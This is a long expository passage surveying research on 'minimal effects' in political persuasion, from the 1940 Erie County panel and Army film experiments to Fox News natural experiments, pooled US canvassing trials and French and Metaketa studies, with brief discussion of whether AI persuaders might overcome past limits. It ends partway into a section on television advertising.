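# Minimal effects: how far campaigns, propaganda and AI can change minds

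## What "minimal effects" means and how persuasion is measured

Political scientists and communication researchers use "minimal effects" to describe an old finding that campaigns and propaganda change few people's views or votes on average, and mostly reinforce what people already think. The evidence comes from American elections, advertising, broadcasting and wartime leaflets. Even when the average effect is minimal, some people do change their minds, sometimes in opposite directions that cancel out, and a shift of half a percentage point can decide a close election.

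Researchers disagree about why the average effect is so small. One explanation is that audiences are hard to persuade because they hold settled beliefs, distrust whoever is trying to persuade them, and forget what they hear. The other is that the persuaders were weak. Most had only a leaflet, a thirty-second advertisement or a volunteer with a script, and their targets often didn't notice. Both explanations predict weak results from past campaigns, but they have different implications for what a better-informed, more patient and cheaper persuader could do. If audiences are the obstacle, an AI system that argues with millions of people at once will face it too. If weak persuaders are the obstacle, past failures are a bad guide to what such a system could achieve, and the 2024–2026 experiments in which chatbots argued with voters are more relevant evidence.

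### How the thesis arose

The minimal effects thesis began as a reaction to fear of propaganda. After 1918 many writers believed propaganda was enormously powerful. German commanders blamed Allied leaflets for the collapse of their soldiers' morale, and the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), ranked propaganda beside military and economic pressure as a chief weapon against an enemy. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call this view the "magic bullet" theory, in which a message has the same direct effect on everyone in the audience. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion seemed to support the theory. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that at least six million Americans listened and that the play badly frightened at least one million of them. But its effect varied with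 education, contrary to the theory. In a survey that Cantril used, 46 percent of listeners with only a grammar-school education thought the play was news, compared with 28 percent of college graduates.

The first close study of a whole election campaign came in 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term against the Republican Wendell Willkie. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet chose Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 people and whose presidential vote had stayed close to the nation's all century. In May, interviewers visited every fourth house. From the roughly 3,000 people they met, the team drew four matched groups of 600. They questioned the main group, called the panel, every month until November, seven times in all. They went back to each of the other groups only once, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated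 questioning was changing people's minds. These groups' answers hardly differed from the panel's, so the team could treat the changes in the panel as real.

They published the results as *The People's Choice*, which became the founding evidence for minimal effects. According to Lowery and De Fleur, more than half of the voters had picked a candidate before the first interview, and the campaign mainly gave them reasons to keep their choice (reinforcement). About 14 percent began without a conscious choice, then settled on the candidate whom people of their background usually favoured (activation). Only about 8 percent switched from one candidate to the other (conversion). Background strongly predicted how people voted. The team built an index from social status, religion, and residence in town or country; 74 percent of the people it marked as most Republican voted for Willkie, and 83 percent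 of those it marked as most Democratic voted for Roosevelt.

Many respondents also heard or read little of the campaign. In its last twelve days, 54 percent listened to at least one political talk on the radio, 51 percent read at least one front-page campaign story and 26 percent read a magazine article about it. These were largely the same people, and the rest "did not even get their feet wet," according to the original book.

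In the preface to the second edition, reprinted in the Greek translation *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (2025), Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed how a steady total can hide individual changes. They compared what 483 panel members intended in October with what they did in November. The Democratic share barely moved, from 42 to 41 percent, but 13 percent of the panel members did something other than they had planned. Most of these changes were between voting and not voting. Of the 396 people who had named a party in October, just 11, or under 3 percent, voted for the other one. Of the 65 who had said they would not vote, six did. All six voted for Willkie and said that a Republican party worker had called on them at the last moment.

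The Erie County design has a serious gap, though, because everyone in the county lived through the same campaign and there was no unexposed group to compare them with. A voter who stayed loyal from May to November might have done so anyway, or might have drifted away if the party had not campaigned, and the panel data cannot show which. The media scholar Maxwell McCombs, in his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, writes that some of the findings reflect the period before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party.

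The US Army supplied the missing comparison group. It had commissioned Frank Capra's *Why We Fight* films to explain the war to recruits, and it asked a team of psychologists whether they worked. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported the tests in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They showed a film to some units and not to others, then gave all the men a questionnaire. Men who had watched *The Battle of Britain* knew far more about the air war of 1940, and some adopted the film's interpretation of events, but their willingness to fight hardly differed from that of men who had not seen it. Nobody could skip the film, and no rival film argued the other way, so the result is early evidence that something in the audience resists persuasion. It was also a hard test, because a film lasting under an hour had to change men's readiness to risk their lives.

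Another of the team's experiments points the other way. The psychologists compared a talk that gave one side of an argument with a talk that gave both. The one-sided talk did better with men who already agreed, and the two-sided talk with men who had started out opposed. Prior beliefs mattered, but so did skill in fitting the message to the listener. The communication scholar Wilbur Schramm reprinted the experiment in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), a reader that grew out of training material for the US Information Agency, the government's overseas information service.

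Joseph Klapper pulled such findings together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He argued that mass communication does not ordinarily change people by itself but works through other influences: people choose what they read and hear, interpret it to suit their beliefs, remember the agreeable parts, and listen to family and friends. As a result, he thought, messages usually reinforce the views people already hold. He allowed for exceptions, such as new issues on which people have no opinion to defend. His summary became the standard statement of minimal effects, and much of the later evidence is consistent with it, including a 2018 pooled analysis of forty-nine American field experiments on campaign contact.

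### Averages, points and kinds of experiment

Modern studies measure persuasion with an average treatment effect, which is the difference in an outcome between people randomly given a message and people who were not. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the message, so the difference between them estimates the message's effect.

A "point" can mean two things. Some studies report percentage points of vote share, where a one-point rise means one more voter in every hundred backs the persuader's side. If that voter comes over from the opponent, the gap between the candidates narrows by two points. Other studies ask people to rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100. A three-point rise in the average rating could mean that everyone's rating rose slightly or that a few people's rose a lot. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still dislikes the candidate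 and will almost certainly vote the same way, so a rise in ratings is usually larger than the change in votes it would produce.

The measured effect also depends on the setting. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who is sent a message in the course of ordinary life, and many of those people throw away the leaflet or do not answer the door. In a survey or laboratory experiment, recruited participants have to look at the message, which researchers call forced exposure. A natural experiment uses accidental differences in exposure instead of random assignment, for example by comparing areas that a broadcast signal reached with areas it did not.

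Two American studies show the difference. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers door to door to urge randomly chosen New Haven voters to vote. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), reports that turnout was 47.2 percent among the targeted voters and 44.8 percent among the others, a gap of 2.4 points. But the canvassers reached only 27.9 percent of the targeted voters. In the early 1990s Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar brought people in southern California into a laboratory and showed some of them a thirty-second political advertisement. Support for the party behind the advertisement was 53.0 percent without it and 56.8 percent with it, a gap of 3.8 points. In this study, everyone in the treated group saw the message.

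Forced exposure gives larger estimates partly because it avoids dilution. If a message moves everyone who sees it by four points, but only a quarter of the targets see it, the average effect across all targets is one point. Participants in an experiment also pay closer attention than someone washing up with the television on. Researchers usually question them within minutes, before the effect has had time to decay, and opponents have no chance to reply. Forced exposure also includes people who would never have chosen to watch. This can lower the estimate if they are loyal opponents who won't change their minds, or raise it if they have little interest in politics and few fixed opinions.

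Small effects are also hard to distinguish from zero. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an online advertising test on more than a million and a half Yahoo users. The group assigned to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3 percent more than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. A 3 percent rise in sales might well pay for a campaign. "No significant effect" therefore means that the range of possible effects includes zero, and in a small study that range can be very wide.

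### The persuasion rate

Average effects from different settings are hard to compare, because messages reach different shares of people and start from different levels of support. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore introduced the persuasion rate, which estimates the share of people who changed because of a message, among those who received it and were not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

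$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

with these meanings:

- $f$ is the persuasion rate.
- $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment group and of the control group who do what the persuader wants, such as turning out to vote.
- $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group who actually receive the message.
- $y_0$ is the share who would do it if there were no message at all. Researchers who cannot observe it use $y_C$ in its place.

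The formula assumes that the share of any group who act is the share who would have acted anyway, $y_0$, plus the share who were persuaded. The persuaded are a fraction $f$ of those who got the message and would not otherwise have acted, so their share of the group is $e \times f \times (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's cancels the first term and leaves $y_T - y_C = (e_T - e_C) \times f \times (1 - y_0)$. Solving for $f$ gives the formula.

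The correction can be large. In an example by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but only 10 percent of the targets receive it and 80 percent of them would have voted anyway. The rate is then 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent, meaning the mailing persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded. For the New Haven canvassers, the rate is 0.024 / (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6 percent.

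The best-known application is a natural experiment. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996, and cable companies, most of them local monopolies with limited room for new channels, added it at different times. Neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had the channel for reasons unrelated to politics. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News by 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns where cable carried it. The study also found that these towns had not already been drifting to the right between 1988 and 1996, before the channel could have influenced anyone.

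To turn that shift into a persuasion rate, they needed to know how many extra people watched. A strict measure, from survey data, counted people whose week-long viewing diary showed at least one full half hour of the channel. Availability on cable raised that audience by 3.7 points in comparisons of towns within the same congressional district, and by 2.5 points within the same county. A looser measure counted anyone who recalled watching in the past seven days. For CNN, the looser audience was 3.43 times the strict one, so they multiplied both estimates by that ratio and got 12.7 and 8.6 points.

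The factor $1/(1 - y_0)$ does not quite fit here because the outcome is a share of votes cast. A Democrat who switches gives the Republicans a vote and takes one from the Democrats, whereas a non-voter who turns out only adds a vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan allow for both by using turnout squared divided by the share of adults who voted Democratic, which is 0.560² / 0.306, or about 1.024. With the looser definition of the audience, the comparison within districts gives $f$ = 1.024 × 0.0042 / 0.1271, or 3.4 percent. The comparison within counties gives 1.024 × 0.0069 / 0.0860, or about 8.3 percent on their unrounded figures. With the strict definition, the rates are 11.6 percent within districts and 28.3 percent within counties.

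Fox News won over between 3 and 28 percent of the viewers who were not already voting Republican, depending on who counts as a viewer and which towns serve as the comparison. DellaVigna and Kaplan had reported no effect in an earlier draft. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they used a baseline of 4 to 8 percent. Nationally, the effect came to perhaps 200,000 votes, or 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points. That was small compared with the 3.5-point swing between the two elections in the same towns, but they thought it was probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

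The table compares five such results. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated the rate for the laboratory advertisement, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow list the others.

| Message | Kind of test | Outcome | Without message | With message | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven 1998 | Field | Turnout | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven 1998 | Field | Turnout | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
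| Phone calls by a youth group, four cities, 2000 | Field | Turnout | 66.0% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 20.4% |
| Thirty-second political advertisement, 1990s | Laboratory | Vote for sponsor's party | 53.0% | 56.8% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Fox News on cable, 2000 | Natural | Republican vote share | 56.0% | 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |

The advertisement produced a much larger average shift than Fox News did, but a lower persuasion rate. The rate puts both on one scale, but a half-minute film that everyone watches is a very different treatment from a news channel that a few people watch for months. Most of the larger rates in the table also concern turnout, which involves getting sympathetic people to the polls, whereas the claim of minimal effects is mainly about changing whom people support.

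The persuasion rate also has weaknesses. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that it varies with the quality of the message, the sender's motives and the receivers' prior beliefs. It also depends on small choices in the calculation. For an experiment that gave Virginia households a free subscription to the *Washington Post* before an election, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a rate of 10.9 percent, while DellaVigna and Gentzkow, who start from a different baseline for the Democratic vote, calculate 19.5 percent. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee define a causal persuasion rate: among people who would not have acted without the message, the share who act when they receive it. They show that the usual formula often gives a higher figure than this. Published rates are therefore best read as rough and probably too high.

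### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the most influential account of why some people change their minds and others do not in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a person must first receive a message, meaning they come across it and take it in, and then accept it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

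Political awareness makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one that clashes with their loyalties, because they know enough to spot the clash. The people easiest to move are therefore those who follow politics moderately. Suppose the other party sends out a message. Inattentive voters have a 10 percent chance of receiving it and a 60 percent chance of accepting it if they do, so 6 percent change their minds. Highly attentive voters have a 90 percent chance of receiving it but only a 5 percent chance of accepting it, so 4.5 percent change. For voters in between, the chances are 50 and 40 percent, so 20 percent change.

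The Erie County panel fits the low end of this pattern. Lowery and De Fleur describe undecided voters who were in that sense open to argument but took little interest in the election, and so paid little attention to the propaganda meant for them.

Zaller added that people seldom hold finished opinions. When asked a question, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. A message they heard five minutes earlier is likely to be among them, but a month later it may not be. On this view, part of the effect measured in an immediate survey reflects what is fresh in memory, which is one reason to check how long each effect lasted.

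### Four limits on persuasion

Schramm compared communication to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The source may lack good information, interference or competition may keep the signal from getting through, or the receiver may be unable or unwilling to respond as the sender hopes. These links correspond closely to four limits that can keep an effect small.

The limit of the audience is the resistance a message meets after it arrives, from prior beliefs, party loyalty, distrust and forgetting. This limit would apply to any persuader, human or machine. The Army films are a fair example, since the men watched and learned from them but their will to fight stayed much the same. An AI system could perhaps find the few arguments that overcome a particular person's objections, but that would show that earlier persuaders had lacked skill. The true limit of the audience is the resistance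 that remains after the best available argument, so measuring it requires a very good persuader.

The persuader's limit is a shortage of skill, information, labour or money, and AI has the best chance of overcoming it. Canvassers get tired, know little about the person at the door and are paid by the hour. A language model can answer the objection a voter raises, at any length, for very little money. If this limit explains most past failures, effects should grow as persuaders improve. The one-sided and two-sided talks of the 1940s are slight evidence that fitting the argument to the listener helps.

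The limit of reach applies when people never see a message or don't pay attention to it. AI makes messages cheap to produce, but that doesn't get people to read them. Voters in Erie County did not lack campaign material in 1940. Adding Fox News to a town's cable service raised the channel's audience, by a strict measure, by only three or four percentage points. An AI persuader would escape this limit where people already come to it, for instance when they ask political questions of a chatbot they use for other things, but would face it in full when it has to seek people out.

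Competition limits persuasion when opposing messages cancel each other. Two equally good campaigns can each have a large effect but together leave the vote unchanged, and someone who looked only at the final result would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller Fox News effect in towns with more cable channels, which is consistent with rival sources weakening a message. An AI used by only one side could escape this limit, but the limit would return once both sides had comparable systems, perhaps with more messages from each.

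A small average effect isn't enough to tell which limit produced it. A mailing that shifts nobody might have been thrown away unread, read and dismissed, or answered the next day by the other party's mailing. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, comparing the same message with and without forced exposure, a better and a worse persuader before the same audience, or a campaign with and without a reply. The political scientist James Druckman describes persuasion research as fragmented, with few findings that hold across settings. He proposes sorting results by speaker, audience, message, outcome measured and setting, which includes competition. Studies often differ in all of these at once, so any of the four limits could explain a gap between their results.

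## Forty-nine field experiments on campaign contact in the United States

Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled forty earlier experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the broadest test of minimal effects in real elections. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and doorstep visits on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. In such an election, a Republican usually faces a Democrat, and voters know each candidate's party. Campaign contact seemed to have more effect in primaries, where one party's supporters choose its nominee, and on ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a law. Early contact in general elections also seemed to persuade voters, but the effect soon faded.

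### How forty experiments became one number

Kalla and Broockman looked for every study that could isolate the effect of campaign contact in American elections. Most were randomised trials, and a few were natural experiments or similar designs. They emailed their list to other researchers and asked what was missing. They learned of at least five experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up, which suggests that published studies are skewed towards those that found an effect.

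They converted each result into percentage points of vote share, using the average effect on all the voters a campaign had chosen to contact. They excluded effects that researchers had found only in a subgroup after looking at the data, because searching enough subgroups will nearly always turn up one that seems to respond.

Where they could, Kalla and Broockman also estimated a campaign's effect on the people it reached. In a 2008 canvass for Barack Obama in Wisconsin, support for Obama was 1.88 points lower among voters on the canvassers' list than among the others. Kalla and Broockman assumed that the canvassers had spoken to a fifth of the list, and dividing −1.88 by 0.2 gives −9.4 points per person reached. The pooled figures therefore mostly don't account for the fact that campaigns reach only some of the voters they target.

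The 29 estimates for contact within two months of election day averaged 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. The upper end would mean about one voter persuaded for every 175 contacted.

The interval depends heavily on a single study. Pooling gives precise experiments more weight, and the published figures imply that one mail experiment, which Alan Gerber reported in 2004, has about 70 percent of the total weight. It found an effect of 0.01 points. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points and the interval widens to roughly −0.4 to 1.2, which includes both zero and an effect of a full point.

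The evidence on personal contact was even thinner. The average effect in the eight existing studies of personal contact close to an election was −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of five points to a gain of one. Doorstep visits raise turnout more than other methods do, but these studies don't show that they also persuade better.

### Nine experiments with Working America

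To fill that gap, Kalla and Broockman advised Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a major American trade union federation. Working America pays canvassers to go door to door, usually for Democrats. Seven of the nine studies were randomised experiments, and the other two compared voters without random assignment. The nine covered two elections in 2015 and the 2016 general election.

Each experiment began with a list of voters whom Working America thought persuadable. A separate polling division wrote to them and offered to pay them to take an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural matters. Neither the letter nor the survey mentioned Working America, so respondents had little reason to connect the survey with a later knock at the door. Working America then randomly assigned those who had completed the survey to either its usual persuasion visit or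 a placebo visit. Both visits opened with the same words, but once the canvasser had found the right person, the placebo script moved to an unrelated topic, such as where the voter got their news. Several days later the pollsters sent a new survey to everyone in either group who had opened the door.

The placebo keeps voters whom canvassers never reach from diluting the measured effect. If canvassers reach one voter in five, a study of the whole list needs about twenty-five times as many people as a study of only those they reach. Placebo visits show who in the comparison group would have opened the door to a persuasion visit, so researchers can drop anyone who didn't open the door from both groups.

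The conversations were short. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they would vote for, said that Working America was independent of any party, and then described the candidates' records on that issue. In North Carolina, voters who chose Donald Trump heard only a brief endorsement of Hillary Clinton and got a leaflet before the conversation ended.

Kalla and Broockman combined survey answers on vote choice and opinions of the candidates into one index and measured effects on it in standard deviations, a unit of how much people differ from one another. In an evenly split electorate, one standard deviation of the vote is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.01 standard deviations is about half a point. The randomised experiments in the final two months of 2016 had an average effect of −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction,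 give or take two points. When Kalla and Broockman added all their late studies to the earlier ones on personal contact, the average was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. Six weeks before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation's canvassing raised support for its candidate, Jim Kenney, by about 11 points. A survey in the last week found a gain of nine points, but it had only 155 respondents and could not rule out zero. In North Carolina in 2016, the organisation's visits raised turnout by nearly two points, an effect 43 percent larger than such visits usually have.

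### What an estimate of zero rules out

The pooled figures make it unlikely that one ordinary visit or phone call near a general election moves the average voter by more than about a point and a half. Smaller effects remain possible and could matter in a close race. The pooled figures also give little information about any single campaign. In Ohio in August 2016, canvassers spoke to 761 people, and 385 of them answered a survey shortly afterwards. Estimates from samples of that size have a margin of error of several points.

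Nearly all the experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, not a whole campaign. A campaign contacts many voters several times, and effects too small for any experiment to detect might add up. Kalla and Broockman suggest testing this by randomising entire strategies, for example by having a party choose at random which districts to target.

The results also don't cover the effects of a candidate's positions or of efforts to raise turnout. A candidate who drops an unpopular policy may gain votes, even if a leaflet advertising the old policy gains none. Kalla and Broockman think that in 2016 Working America's canvassers would have won more net votes by getting existing supporters to the polls than by trying to persuade people.

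These experiments do not fit the familiar explanation that minimal effects arise because each side's messages cancel the other's. An opposing campaign does not know which voters the researchers treated, so it cannot reply only to them. Competition may still matter, because by October treated and untreated voters alike have heard a great deal from both sides. In an election-day survey of 5,446 people, 92 percent remembered campaign contact through television.

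In the same survey, only 38 percent of the 718 respondents whom Working America had canvassed recalled any campaign contacting them in person, compared with 24 percent of the other respondents. Kalla and Broockman treat a face-to-face conversation as proof that the voter received the message, but some of these voters may not have taken in much of it.

### Early contact works, then fades

The clearest exception concerns timing. Four studies contacted voters well before a general election and surveyed them soon afterwards and again later. Three also tested the same kind of contact close to election day. The table gives effects in percentage points.

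| Contact | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, late survey | Late contact, late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, Washington state special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

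All four early effects were statistically significant, and none of the later ones was. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that few people are thinking about a Senate race in August, so a canvasser can bring up a point in one candidate's favour. By October, they argue, voters have heard the same point and the other side's reply in the news, and party loyalty matters more to them, so the early effect disappears and a new visit adds nothing.

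Four studies are not many, and some of the fading may be statistical. Significant effects are often overestimated by chance, so a second measurement tends to be smaller even if nobody has forgotten anything. The prediction also failed in Ohio's earliest test, where visits in late May and early June raised support for Ted Strickland, the Democratic Senate candidate, by only 0.3 points in a survey a few weeks later. However, the sample was too small to rule out a gain of several points. The average of all eleven early estimates was 2.13 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 4.45. The interval excludes zero only if one campaign's seven mostly weak results are left out.

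Even so, the pattern matters when interpreting reports of successful persuasion. Survey experiments usually take place outside the most intense part of a campaign and question people immediately after showing them a message, and field experiments also find effects under those conditions.

### Canvassing that backfired

A visit can also reduce support for a candidate. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, studied the Wisconsin canvass for Obama in an experiment with 56,000 voters that also tested phone calls and mail. The campaign contacted people from 9 October 2008, and pollsters questioned them between 21 and 23 October. Support fell by 1.88 points among voters on the canvass list, with a standard error of 1.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the appeals possibly reduced support for Obama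 and almost certainly did not increase it. The Monkey Cage's *Did a Pro-Obama Canvass Produce McCain Supporters?* (2013) reports that the loss was concentrated among infrequent voters, who were the least likely to turn out, so Obama probably lost few votes.

The canvass also made infrequent voters less willing to answer the follow-up survey, which is a problem for any experiment that measures persuasion by survey. If a visit irritates lukewarm supporters so much that they ignore the pollster, the canvassed voters who do respond will differ from the comparison group even if nobody has changed their mind. The Working America experiments share this risk. In the first survey after the August visits in Ohio, 47 percent of the voters in the persuasion group responded, compared with 54 percent in the placebo group. Kalla and Broockman found no clear imbalance between the respondents in the two groups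 before the visits, but they could compare only the traits they had recorded.

Their pooled analysis also contains a small error in its data for this study. The appendix lists the effect of the Wisconsin phone calls as −1.05 points across the whole list and +7.5 points per person reached. The second figure should be the first divided by the share reached, which cannot change the sign, so one of the two must be wrong. The estimate is so imprecise that correcting it would barely change the pooled average for all contact.

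### Finding the few who can be persuaded

If contact persuades some voters and alienates others, a campaign could gain a lot by finding out who is in each group. In three of the cases Kalla and Broockman examined, contact close to a general election seemed to work. Each time, the campaign had spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters and faced an opponent with an unusual weakness.

Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to identify those who supported its cause. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights, so the group mailed them the facts. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson, who ran the experiment, found that the mailing corrected the mistake and raised the vote for the senator's opponent by 3.9 points. But the method works only with the minority of voters who answer a survey first.

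In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that stopped transgender people from using the bathrooms of their choice. The flyers blamed the law for lost jobs and investment. Black voters moved towards the Democrat, while white voters seemed to move away from him. Working America had not expected this and took many white voters off its list, which made the programme's average effect more likely to be positive.

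In Ohio it used an experiment in the same way to choose whom to visit about the presidential race. The later visits raised support for Clinton by 2.75 points (interval 0.30 to 5.20). Kalla and Broockman estimated this by surveying voters five times over the closing weeks and comparing how opinions changed among voters canvassers had visited and voters they had not. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the two groups' opinions might have diverged even without the visits.

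Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, estimate that such targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race. Across the presidential and Senate races in both Ohio and North Carolina, including these successes, the later visits gained an average of about 0.9 points, and the interval includes zero. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three exceptions could be flukes.

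### Where party labels don't help

Campaigns on ballot measures persuade people. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 points across 23 estimates, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. Twelve of the estimates come from a single mail experiment, but most of the others are in the same direction. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.51 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and its interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42. Kalla and Broockman call the primary result significant, although their interval includes zero.

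Working America's record makes the contrast clearer because the persuader was roughly the same each time. Its canvassers gained 6.5 points on a 2011 Ohio ballot measure about collective bargaining and 11 points in the Philadelphia primary, but close to nothing in the last weeks of the 2016 general election.

The North Carolina experiment offers an even closer comparison because the same visits covered four races. Canvassers argued for Clinton and endorsed the Democratic Senate candidate aloud, and left leaflets about the races for governor and a state Supreme Court seat. Only the court race was nonpartisan. Support in that race rose by nearly 9 points, while the effects in the other three ranged from −1.3 to 3.7 points and were not significant. But people may have answered the survey at home with the leaflet in front of them, which they would not have had in the voting booth.

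Party labels aren't the only difference between these contests, though. Voters also know far less about a judge than about a presidential candidate, so the visits might have worked because they brought news. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, set out to separate the two explanations. On one account, voters stay loyal to their party whatever they learn. On the other, which they call quasi-Bayesian, voters weigh each new piece of information against what they already know. A simple version of the second idea is

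$$\text{change in opinion} = (m - b) \times \frac{u}{u + n}$$

where $b$ is the voter's present opinion of a candidate, $m$ is the opinion the message points to, $u$ is how uncertain the voter is and $n$ is how unreliable the message seems (both as variances). Suppose a voter rates a candidate at 40 out of 100 and hears something that points to 60. If $u$ and $n$ are equal, the rating rises by 10 points. If the voter knows the candidate so well that $u$ is only a nineteenth of $n$, it rises by 1 point. Both voters follow the same rule, and neither needs any party loyalty to end up where they do.

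In the 2020 presidential election, voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been president for nearly four years. Broockman and Kalla ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages. Messages persuaded voters more when they were about the candidate those voters knew less about. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain this difference, since a loyal voter could dismiss either kind of message.

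Because these experiments used forced exposure, they are more useful for comparing messages than for estimating how much a real campaign can achieve. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that such studies probably overstate what campaigns do in the field, because they isolate one message from the noise of a real election or take place when voters' party identities are not fully active.

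### Evidence from other countries

Experiments outside the United States have had mixed results. The strongest counterexample comes from France. During François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, volunteers knocked on about five million doors, and the economist Vincent Pons helped randomise which precincts they visited. He reported the results in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018). Because he randomised precincts, he could use official vote counts instead of surveys, whose results depend on who responds. The visits did not raise turnout, but they raised Hollande's share of the vote in the first round and, by Pons's estimate, accounted for a quarter of his winning margin in the second. The effect persisted in later elections.

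Hollande won by a little over three points, so a quarter of the margin amounts to roughly 0.4 points of vote share nationally. The effect on the people who talked to a volunteer must have been larger, since most of the country never did. The effect occurred shortly before the vote, in a contest where everyone knew the candidates' parties, and Kalla and Broockman expect no effect under those conditions. French voters may have weaker party ties than Americans, or Hollande's volunteers may have been better placed to persuade, but one experiment is not enough to test these explanations.

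However, a group of coordinated trials known as Metaketa found no overall evidence that informing voters changed how they voted. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) planned seven experiments in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, each giving voters nonpartisan information about their politicians' performance. The teams agreed on the analysis before they saw any data, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering result. The finding is hard to explain if persuasion depends only on information, because many of these voters knew little about their representatives beforehand. To persuade, new facts may also have to come from a source the voter trusts and concern something the voter cares about.

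### Which limit was binding

Low reach limited these campaigns. Kalla and Broockman assumed that the Wisconsin campaign spoke to only about 20 percent of the voters on its canvass list and 14 percent of those on its phone list. But low reach cannot explain why the people who did have a conversation hardly changed their minds.

The best explanation for these small effects is that, by October of a presidential year, most Americans had a party to follow and had already heard most of what a canvasser could tell them. The 2020 experiments suggest that familiarity accounts for at least part of this resistance. In principle, a persuader could overcome that part by telling voters something they don't yet know and would care about, as the Oregon mailing did for a small group. Party loyalty would be harder to overcome, and the American experiments do not show how much of the resistance comes from loyalty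 and how much from familiarity.

The experiments also tested a narrow range of persuaders. Working America's canvassers were good by the standards of their trade, but they followed a script for a few minutes, and with some scripts they dropped the subject when a voter backed the other candidate. In Ohio, canvassers tried a longer script, asking voters about their experience of the economy and describing their own. It did no better than the standard script, although the test was too small to detect a modest difference. No experiment tried a persuader who could answer any objection or come back the next day with a better argument. The new evidence also comes from one organisation on one side of politics, mostly in 2016. Television and online advertising take a large share of campaign money but account for only a handful of the estimates.

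## Political advertising on television and social media

An advertisement is a weak way to persuade any one person. It lasts half a minute, it gives the campaign no chance to answer objections, and the viewer is usually waiting for something else. Campaigns buy advertisements because they can repeat them to millions of people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports that television takes almost half the budget of a typical campaign for the US Congress. To measure what this spending achieves, researchers have to look for effects of one or two percentage points, and often less.

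### A week of effect in Texas

In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, randomly chose when its advertising would begin in each media market and how much would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising from the opening months of the race. The researchers used a telephone poll to compare opinion in markets where Perry was on the air with opinion in markets where he was not.

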